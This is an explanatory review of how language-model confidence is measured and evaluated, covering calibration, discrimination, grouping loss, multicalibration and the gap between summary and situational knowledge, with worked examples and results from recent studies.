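# Detecting when a language model's confidence rests on shallow surface statistics

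## How a language model's confidence is measured

A language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time, and it computes a probability for every piece it might write next. Those probabilities come from regularities in the training text, and many of them don't determine the correct answer to a question. A model asked which city Barack Obama was born in may answer "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, but Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years, so his name and the city's appear together in a great deal of text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate an error that comes from something the model has learned, here a real association between Obama and Chicago that doesn't indicate where he was born.

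A user sees only a confident answer. The confidence might rest on situational knowledge, the particular fact that decides the case (here, the birthplace), or on summary knowledge, regularities that hold across many cases, such as which names go together. To study whether the model, or someone examining it, can distinguish the two, researchers need a numerical measure of confidence, a way to evaluate that measure, and some understanding of what happens inside the network between the question and the answer.

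### Four sources of a confidence score

Researchers measure a language model's confidence from four sources: the probabilities of the words in its answer, the agreement among its repeated answers, its explicit statement of how sure it is, and its internal activations. *Confidence over Time* (2026), a paper on confidence in step-by-step reasoning, sorts existing methods into the same four groups. The methods differ a lot in the access to the model and the computation they require.

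The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability, the probability the model gave to the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its own answer. This takes a single run but requires access to the probabilities, which a commercial service may not expose. The measure also depends on how the answer is worded. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete with each other for probability even though they are the same answer. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. A variant called P(True) avoids some of these problems. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer and reads off the probability of the single word "True".

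Sample agreement measures confidence by asking a model the same question several times and counting how often the answers match, so it needs only the model's text. The answers can differ because most systems pick tokens partly at random. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which seven of ten answers agree, so the confidence is 0.7. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they spread over the groups. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. Agreement also measures how stable an answer is, which isn't quite the same as how well founded it is. If a model associates Obama with Chicago strongly enough, it could answer "Chicago" ten times out of ten from that association alone.

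Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is how sure a model says it is when asked. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates a numeric form (a probability or score) from a linguistic one, where the reader infers confidence from hedging words. This method also works on any model that returns text, and it adds only a few tokens. However, the model generates the number by the same process as the answer. Lin and colleagues note that the number can therefore match accuracy on average without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular question.

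The remaining source is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes on its way from input to output. A researcher collects questions, marks the model's answers right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict the mark. This requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which in practice mostly means models with downloadable weights. A trained probe takes very little compute to run. The probes that Yang and colleagues built use less per question than generating one token.

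Two confidence scores can also disagree because they measure different things. A model that answers a question correctly in 70% of its attempts should have a confidence score of 0.7 for that question, but each individual answer is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues treat confidence in a single response and confidence in the model's ability to answer the question as separate targets.

In practice, the sources are not interchangeable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three of them, leaving out token probability. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. The rank correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe's reading was 0.086, close to no relation. Some gap was to be expected because the probe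 predicted whether the model's samples would disagree, not whether its answer was correct, but this gap was wider than that difference would suggest.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

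$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence each and gets six right. All ten answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.3.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

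$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, each right answer has a squared error of $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one has a squared error of $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The average is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. A lower average is better, and confident errors raise it the most.

Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which neither number measures directly. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The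 model that gives 90% to everything scores 0.5 because every pair ties.

A model's confidence can score perfectly on either calibration or discrimination and still do badly on the other. Every case in the table uses the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and only the confidence differs. Confidence is grouped into bins 0.1 wide.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
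| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

The model that always gives 60% is perfectly calibrated and useless for deciding which answers to trust. The one that gives 95% and 85% has the worst ECE in the table and separates right from wrong without a single mistake. (ECE also depends on the bins. With bins 0.2 wide, all ten of those answers land together and the ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31, though nothing about the model has changed.)

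A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence that a model's confidence rests on situational knowledge (the facts of the particular question) rather than summary knowledge (how often the model tends to be right on similar questions). A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time has a low ECE, but it could get that figure from summary knowledge alone.

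Ghosh and colleagues had three confidence scores for each of 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than sample agreement, 0.037 against 0.070, because it stayed near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%. Sample agreement had twice the resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It also had the better Brier score overall (0.147 against 0.171, where lower is better).

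Poor calibration is also the easier of the two faults to repair. With some labelled answers, a researcher can learn that the model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and relabel those scores as 60%. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Yang and colleagues tried such a repair on the stated confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They measured error as the squared difference between the model's confidence on a question and its accuracy over 100 attempts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the repair reduced the error from 0.467, which was worse than the 0.311 for random numbers, to 0.027. Most of that improvement probably comes from learning that the model fails nearly all of these questions, so assigning low confidence to every answer gives a small error. On TriviaQA, an easier set,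 the same repair reduced the error only from 0.246 to 0.166, while a probe reached 0.116.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Scores alone do not show where an answer came from, so some researchers look inside the network. Nearly all the models they study are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called a representation, for each token of the text and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, parallel units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, updates each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position.

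The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". In outline it has three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the representation of the subject. By the middle of the network, the vector at the last token of "Beats Music" carries many facts and associations about the company.
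2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last position, which has by then already taken in the relation (here, ownership).
3. Upper layers extract the one attribute that fits the relation, and the model writes it.

The boundary between carrying and extracting is blurry. In the original experiments, attention heads often extracted the answer from the subject's representation as they carried it.

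The evidence for enrichment comes from translating the subject's vector back into words. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across subjects, close to half of the top fifty words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When Geva and colleagues switched off early MLP blocks in GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30%.

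To study the later steps, they stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, mostly when they blocked earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. The eventual answer ranked on average around 1,000th among the words in the subject's vector, and attention raised it to first. They saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, so the account does not explain the other 30% or so.

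Later work supports this outline but complicates it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the same role for early MLP blocks in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contributed more. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, recalling a typical fact takes several layers, often not adjacent, and that a different set of layers can usually recall it too. Some facts also change over time, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, which was Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. For such facts, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) showed in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that the year affects the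 answer along two routes, one through the subject's representation and one directly to the last position.

In the 2023 study, Geva and colleagues analysed only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their account describes how the model produces right answers but doesn't establish that it produces wrong ones differently. An enriched representation of Obama would presumably include Chicago as well as Honolulu.

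### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Three tools recur in this research, and they support claims of different strength.

A probe that predicts correctness from a layer's activations shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that probes detect correlations. The probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies correct answers, such as an easy topic.

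In a causal intervention, researchers change something inside the network and record what happens to the output. They might block attention, or use activation patching, which copies a vector from one run into another, such as from a prompt about 2010 into an otherwise identical prompt about 2020. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept such results as evidence that the change has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researchers have found the only mechanism or that the effect will hold on new prompts.

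Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. Joshi and colleagues caution that these features are one workable description of the activations and may not be the only one.

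## Summary knowledge and situational knowledge

Summary knowledge (regularities across many cases) and situational knowledge (the facts that decide one case) can produce the same answer with the same confidence. Summary knowledge includes how often something happens, what the usual answer is, and which names often appear together. A model may have stored a situational fact in training or may read it in the prompt.

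We can test which kind of knowledge a model uses by comparing two cases that share every general feature and differ only in the deciding fact, such as two people with the same surname who come from different countries. A model that uses only summary knowledge gives the same answer with the same confidence in both cases, while a model with situational knowledge answers differently. Most real confidence mixes the two kinds of knowledge, so it is usually more sensible to ask how much of the confidence would change if the deciding fact changed.

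A fact in the prompt counts as situational knowledge only if the model can connect it to the answer. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, collected 243 quiz questions, each a series of clues that gradually get easier. Every sentence of clues points to a single answer, so the deciding information is present from the start. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct were nevertheless overconfident early on, while the clues were still hard. One question described Van Gogh's self-portraits through a cloned body part and a Japanese print, and GPT-4o answered "Rodin statues". (The writers had tuned the questions to mislead a weaker model, GPT-3.5, so such errors are probably more common here than in ordinary use.)

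### Two perfectly calibrated forecasters

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 300 of them return within a month. One forecaster knows only this rate and gives every patient a 30% chance of returning. Another has read the patients' charts. She gives 500 patients a 10% chance, and 50 of them return. She gives the other 500 a 50% chance, and 250 of them return.

Both forecasters have an ECE of 0, because each forecast matches the share of patients who return, but their Brier scores differ. The base-rate forecaster's squared error is 0.49 for each of the 300 patients who return and 0.09 for each of the other 700, which averages 0.21. The chart reader's squared error averages 0.09 among low-risk patients and 0.25 among high-risk patients, which gives 0.17 overall.

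A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the difference lies:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $n_k$ of the $N$ cases receive the forecast $p_k$, the event happens in a fraction $o_k$ of those cases, and $\bar{o}$ is the fraction of all cases in which it happens. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the event rate varies between groups of cases with different forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, so it is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ for anyone who forecasts these patients.

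| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: 30% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Chart reader: 10% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Overconfident chart reader: 10% and 80% | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.215 | 0.74 |

The calibrated chart reader's whole advantage is her resolution of 0.04. The table also includes an overconfident colleague who sorts the patients the same way but predicts an 80% chance of return for a group in which only half return. This colleague knows more than the base-rate forecaster but gets a slightly worse Brier score.

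*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this decomposition to a wide class of scores and to events with more than two outcomes. It defines being better informed formally, as sufficiency. One forecaster's numbers are sufficient for another's if they can be used, with some randomizing if needed, to produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as the other's. The chart reader is better informed in this sense because she could imitate the base-rate forecaster by writing 30% for everyone, while he could not imitate her. Bröcker proved that the better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution as the other. The proof does not extend to the overall score when forecasts are miscalibrated, so the overconfident chart reader can still score worse.

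Resolution is therefore better evidence of situational knowledge than calibration is, but it isn't proof. Suppose half the patients were over 70 and the chart reader had looked only at their ages. A two-line table of return rates by age would give the same forecasts, and so the same resolution and Brier score. A language model can gain resolution this way too. If it is less confident about obscure citations than about capital cities, its confidence will help separate right answers from wrong ones, even if it can't tell which particular citations are wrong.

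### When the questions select the exceptions

Another weakness of summary knowledge is that its accuracy depends on which cases come up. Suppose 90% of the people with a certain surname come from one country. A model that relies only on the surname predicts that country every time, with 90% confidence. Across everyone with the surname, it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.09.

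Suppose that people mostly ask about the exceptions, perhaps because unusual backgrounds attract more interest. Of 200 questions, 160 concern people from elsewhere. The model gives the same answer with the same confidence and is right 20% of the time. Its ECE is 0.70 and its Brier score is 0.65. The model has not changed, and the regularity about the surname is still true. A model that knew where each person came from would do equally well on both sets of questions.

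Relabelling 90% as 20% would bring the ECE back to 0 and the Brier score down to 0.16. The model still could not distinguish the 40 correct answers from the others, and the 20% label would be badly wrong as soon as the questions returned to the original mix.

### Grouping loss

In the surname example, 90% is correct for the group and wrong for every person in it, since each answer is simply right or wrong. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a way to estimate this kind of gap between average and individual correctness. They distinguish three quantities. $S$ is the confidence score, $C$ is the actual accuracy among all cases with that score, and $Q$ is the probability of being right given everything available about the individual case. For the Brier score, the decomposition is:

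$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Calibration loss is the reliability term. Grouping loss is the part of the loss that comes from giving one score to cases with different probabilities. In their example, a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 covers one group in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If the groups are the same size and no further facts separate the people within them, the Brier score is 0.24, of which 0.16 is grouping loss and 0.08 is irreducible.

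The same decomposition applies to the earlier examples. If the charts contain all there is to know about the patients, the base-rate forecaster has a grouping loss of 0.04, which equals the resolution the chart reader gained. In the surname example, where birthplaces are on record, the original Brier score of 0.09 is all grouping loss. On the questions about exceptions, the Brier score of 0.65 consists of 0.49 calibration loss and 0.16 grouping loss, and relabelling removes only the calibration loss.

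Nobody can observe $Q$, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with nearly the same confidence, use a decision tree to split them into regions according to the network's internal representation, and compare accuracy across the regions. If the network is right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, a shared confidence of 70% is too high for the first and too low for the second. They fit the tree on one part of the data, measure accuracy on the rest, and correct for small samples and for the width of the confidence bins. The method can't detect differences within a region, so a low estimate doesn't show that the grouping loss is low.

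They applied the method to image classifiers and to BART, an older language model they had fine-tuned to recognise five question topics. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics, but they found it on five new ones, where it remained after they recalibrated the scores.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the idea to models that write free answers. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers. Confidence was close to accuracy for the whole group and for Americans and French people, but it was far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. It also matched accuracy better for famous people than for obscure ones. The good overall calibration would be of little help to a user who asked mainly about Chinese historical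 figures.

Their correction method, called reconfidencing, uses a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups by the model's internal representation, then recalibrates each group separately. For Mistral-7B's stated confidence about who composed a piece of music, ordinary recalibration barely lowered the grouping loss, from 9.55 to 9.13 (all scores are multiplied by 100), while reconfidencing lowered it to 0.89. The Brier score was 34.1 after ordinary recalibration and 26.6 after reconfidencing. The gains were usually smaller for birth dates and company founders, and the method had no advantage on open-ended questions.

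Even a successful repair of this kind improves the system's summary knowledge without adding situational knowledge. If the tree shows that the model is often wrong about obscure composers, it can lower confidence on all of them, but it cannot identify the ones the model gets right.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration turns the same concern into a requirement. Someone chooses a collection of groups in advance, and confidence must match accuracy within every group at every level of confidence. For a group $g$ and a confidence level $p$:

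$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}=p,\ \text{case in } g) = p$$

The groups may overlap, so one question can count as both mathematics and high-school material. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) motivates the requirement with questions about the capitals of US states and questions about citations for theorems in functional analysis. A score could be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations and still be perfectly calibrated overall.

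The basic algorithm repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by the number of cases, and shifts those scores to match the observed accuracy. It repeats the search because each shift may introduce errors in an overlapping group. On the data used for fitting, each correction lowers the Brier score, apart from rounding. With small groups the algorithm starts to fit noise, so Detommaso and colleagues added rules for stopping early and for correcting larger sets at once. They formed the groups by clustering similar prompts or by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

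Multicalibration improved only slightly on ordinary calibration. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average Brier score over four models fell from 0.305 to 0.228 with ordinary calibration and to 0.225 with the main multicalibration method. On TriviaQA, it fell from 0.280 to 0.201 and 0.197, respectively. Most of the benefit came from learning how often the models were right overall, and topic-like groups added little.

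More informative groups help more. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added groups that describe how Qwen3-8B had reasoned before answering, such as whether its written reasoning expressed doubt, revised a claim or checked a step. For example, after calibration by topic, answers to MMLU computer security questions with 70–80% confidence had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%, so they appeared well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers.

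Over four question sets, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. Reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone on every set except PopQA, a set of factual questions, where the Brier score was 0.125 with reasoning groups and 0.114 with topic groups. Signs of hesitation are more specific to a question than its topic is, because they come from the model's attempt at that question. But they are still only a cue, since a model with a strong false association may not hesitate at all, and its wrong answer would then fall in the higher-confidence group.

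Multicalibration can range from average to individual correctness, depending on how the groups are chosen. With one group that contains everything, it is ordinary calibration. Fedorova and colleagues point out that with a separate group for every possible case, it would give the true probability for each one. Detommaso and colleagues give two reasons why nobody can achieve this. Learning those probabilities would require observing every possible prompt and answer. Also, once the question and answer are fixed, the answer may simply be right or wrong, which would make its probability of being correct either 0 or 1.

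### Neighbouring distinctions

The distinction between summary and situational knowledge is easy to confuse with several others, including the one between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would remove it and irreducible if no available information would. A person's birthplace is a settled fact, so a model's uncertainty about it is reducible even if the model has only a surname to go on. The uncertainty about a fair coin toss is irreducible, because someone who knew all the available facts would still give heads a 50% chance. Summary knowledge often leaves reducible uncertainty, but one can't infer this from the confidence score, because 50% could reflect all the available information about the coin or a poor guess about the birthplace.

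Models tend to store more facts about famous people, as the results of Chen and colleagues suggest, so popularity predicts accuracy. But a model can store the deciding fact about an obscure person and have a misleading association with a famous one, such as Obama. A confidence score that rises only with fame would be fairly useful summary knowledge.

Answers also differ in how precise they are. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, call this granularity, the level of abstraction at which a text refers to something. For example, "San Diego", "California" and "the United States" are all correct answers to where Tony Hawk was born. A coarse answer is easier to get right from summary knowledge, since "the United States" is a good guess for an American skateboarder. It can also express real but partial situational knowledge, as when a model has learned the year of a person's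 birth but not the day.

### Training models to answer less precisely when unsure

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters to choose how precisely to answer. The main data were birth and death dates and places for 1,640 prominent people.

For each question, they sampled 20 answers from the model and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of them agreed on. For example, if the sampled dates for Einstein's birth differed in day and month but nearly all fell in 1879, the training answer was "1879". If enough samples gave a usable answer but no value reached 16, the training answer was "I don't know". They also added questions on other subjects, and for these chose the most precise correct answer that the model ranked above 20 wrong alternatives. Then they fine-tuned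 the model on these answers so that it would give the coarser answer in one attempt.

They scored each answer by its usefulness: −1 if wrong, 0 if the model declined to answer, and up to 1 if correct, with more precise answers scoring higher. In one especially informative comparison, they cut all of the untrained model's more precise answers back to a single level of precision, such as the year, choosing the level that gave the best test result. This requires only summary knowledge, namely that the model is usually unreliable about anything finer. The table gives the average usefulness for dates, multiplied by 100.

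| Model | Before training | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.52 | 3.40 | 3.49 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.83 | 15.04 | 29.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.98 | 29.25 | 37.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.63 | 29.85 | 15.52 |

All four models improved with training, but for LFM the best fixed level, the century, did practically as well. Ministral and Qwen did clearly better than their fixed levels, which suggests that they adjusted to the individual question. For Gemma, the largest model, the fixed level did much better than training. The results for places were similar. The three smaller models beat the fixed level by 9 to 20 points, and Gemma ended up slightly worse than before training. The comparison is imperfect because training also changed how often the models declined to answer.

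Ellinger and Groh found that, on three further sets of factual questions, all four models again gave coarser answers more often where the untrained model had been less confident. The strength of the effect varied a lot. When GPT-6 Luna judged precision, the odds of a coarser answer at low confidence were 11.26 times those at high confidence for Qwen on one set, and 1.31 times for LFM on another. Precision is also hard to measure in free text. Two people who compared 200 pairs of answers initially agreed on 68% of them.

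Gemma's results again show the drawback. On subjects left out of the training, its accuracy rose from about 25% to 36%, but the untrained model's answer scored higher more often than the trained model's. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the untrained model won, it had declined to answer and the trained model had given a wrong answer.

The training rewards agreement among a model's own answers, so a model that always answered "Chicago" to the Obama question would learn to keep naming the city. It would become vaguer only if the association between Obama and Chicago were weak enough for its sampled answers to disagree.

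### Hard cases for the definition

When a model correctly infers someone's nationality from their surname, its confidence still rests on summary knowledge, because it would have given the same answer for someone with that surname and a different nationality. So researchers who look inside models separate recalled facts from heuristics, guesses and ordinary text continuation, even when the output is correct.

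Some names are more reliable evidence. A model could infer from the name that the Bank of Japan is the central bank of Japan, without having learned anything about the bank. The same inference fails for the Bank of England, which is the central bank of the whole United Kingdom, so it also relies on a regularity, though one with few exceptions. If the regularity had no exceptions, the name would determine the answer, and relying on it would be as good as knowing the fact.

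Experts are right to use summary knowledge, such as base rates. Suppose a disease affects 2% of people, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, 18 of the 20 who are ill test positive, and so do 98 of the 980 who are healthy. A doctor who sees a positive result should therefore put the chance of illness at 18 in 116, or about 16%. The test result is a fact about this patient, but the doctor needs summary knowledge about the disease and the test to interpret it. A doctor who ignored the base rate might put the chance at 90%, which is far too high.

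Someone who knows only that 90% of people with a given surname come from one country is right to give a 90% chance that a person with that surname comes from there, as long as the question could be about any of them. A careful expert would also know that this figure came from the name alone, and would lower it on learning that the questions were mostly about exceptions. If a model gives 90% without indicating where the number comes from, the user can't make that correction.

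In some cases no available fact decides the outcome. A radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life, and no record about the atom would improve that forecast. With forecasts about people, it is harder to tell whether improvement is possible. If the charts contain everything there is to know about the 1,000 patients, no one can beat the chart reader's Brier score of 0.17, and her remaining errors don't mean she lacked knowledge. If a nurse has noticed which patients have no one at home to help them, a better forecast may be possible. Low resolution can therefore mean either that the forecaster lacks the deciding facts or that no such facts are available. The base-rate forecaster's score would be 0.21 in both situations, and only the chart reader's better score shows that he was missing something.

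## What a model's stated confidence tracks

When a language model answers "Chicago" and says it is 90% sure, the number may track something other than the chance that Chicago is right. It might reflect how plausible the answer looks, or whether the model would keep the answer if it could withdraw it. It might also mostly repeat the kind of number that follows such requests in the training data. If the number measures plausibility, it will be high for any answer of the right general kind, whether or not the model has the fact that decides the question.

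### Early work, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the P(True) score and found that Anthropic's models could partly predict whether their own answers were right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy reasonably well. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models for a best guess and a probability in one reply, without special training. These probabilities were better calibrated than ones estimated by sampling. However, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, and that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide to whether an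 answer was right.

Studies from this period disagree about whether stated numbers beat token probabilities. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers read the probabilities, because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much this matters, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probability. The stated numbers had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than token probability after a bare question (0.568) but lower than token probability after the prompt that had produced the answer (0.757).

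### How newer models do

The percentages small models give for their confidence can still be close to useless. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions. It reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Larger models do better. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering eight models, four of which reason at length before answering.

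| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Kim and Kang | Five models of 7–9 billion parameters | Four sets, averaged | 0.70 | 0.57 or 0.76, depending on the prompt |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Kumaran | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | Two multiple-choice sets | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 |

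The question sets differ in difficulty and format, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Results differed somewhat for Kumaran's reasoning models (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in its thinking mode). Where token probabilities were available for these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven combinations of model and question set. This is probably because a model that has reasoned its way to an answer gives the final token a high probability almost regardless of whether the answer is correct. Even so, the AUROC of stated confidence did not exceed 0.77 for any model, question set or prompt in the study.

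The evidence on leading commercial models is mostly about how they answer rather than the confidence numbers they state. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to decline factual questions when it had no access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Neither finding measures how often an answer is right when the model says 80%, but both suggest that greater capability hasn't removed the tendency to answer too confidently.

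### Dependence on how one asks

The scale a model uses to report its confidence can determine whether the report is informative. Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, and over 98% of the replies were 100. When the model chose from ten labelled confidence classes instead, its replies varied enough to predict its later behaviour. The labelled classes were more informative about later behaviour for the two Gemma models, while the numbers were more informative for GPT-4o and Qwen3.

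A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. TriviaQA lists several accepted spellings of each answer, and Kim and Kang asked models to rate two of them, both correct. The models gave the dataset's main reference answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on the list, and 0.152 more where the two strings differed. The main reference matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. Confidence therefore seems to rise with familiar phrasing, a surface statistic that doesn't make the answer any more correct.

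Instructions that refer to confidence can fail in the same way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to answer only when they were more than a given percentage sure. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100% with 13 of them, and the researchers used the most effective one. Their Gemma results therefore show what the model can do with a well-chosen prompt, which may be more than it does with an ordinary one.

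### Confidence as an estimate of correctness

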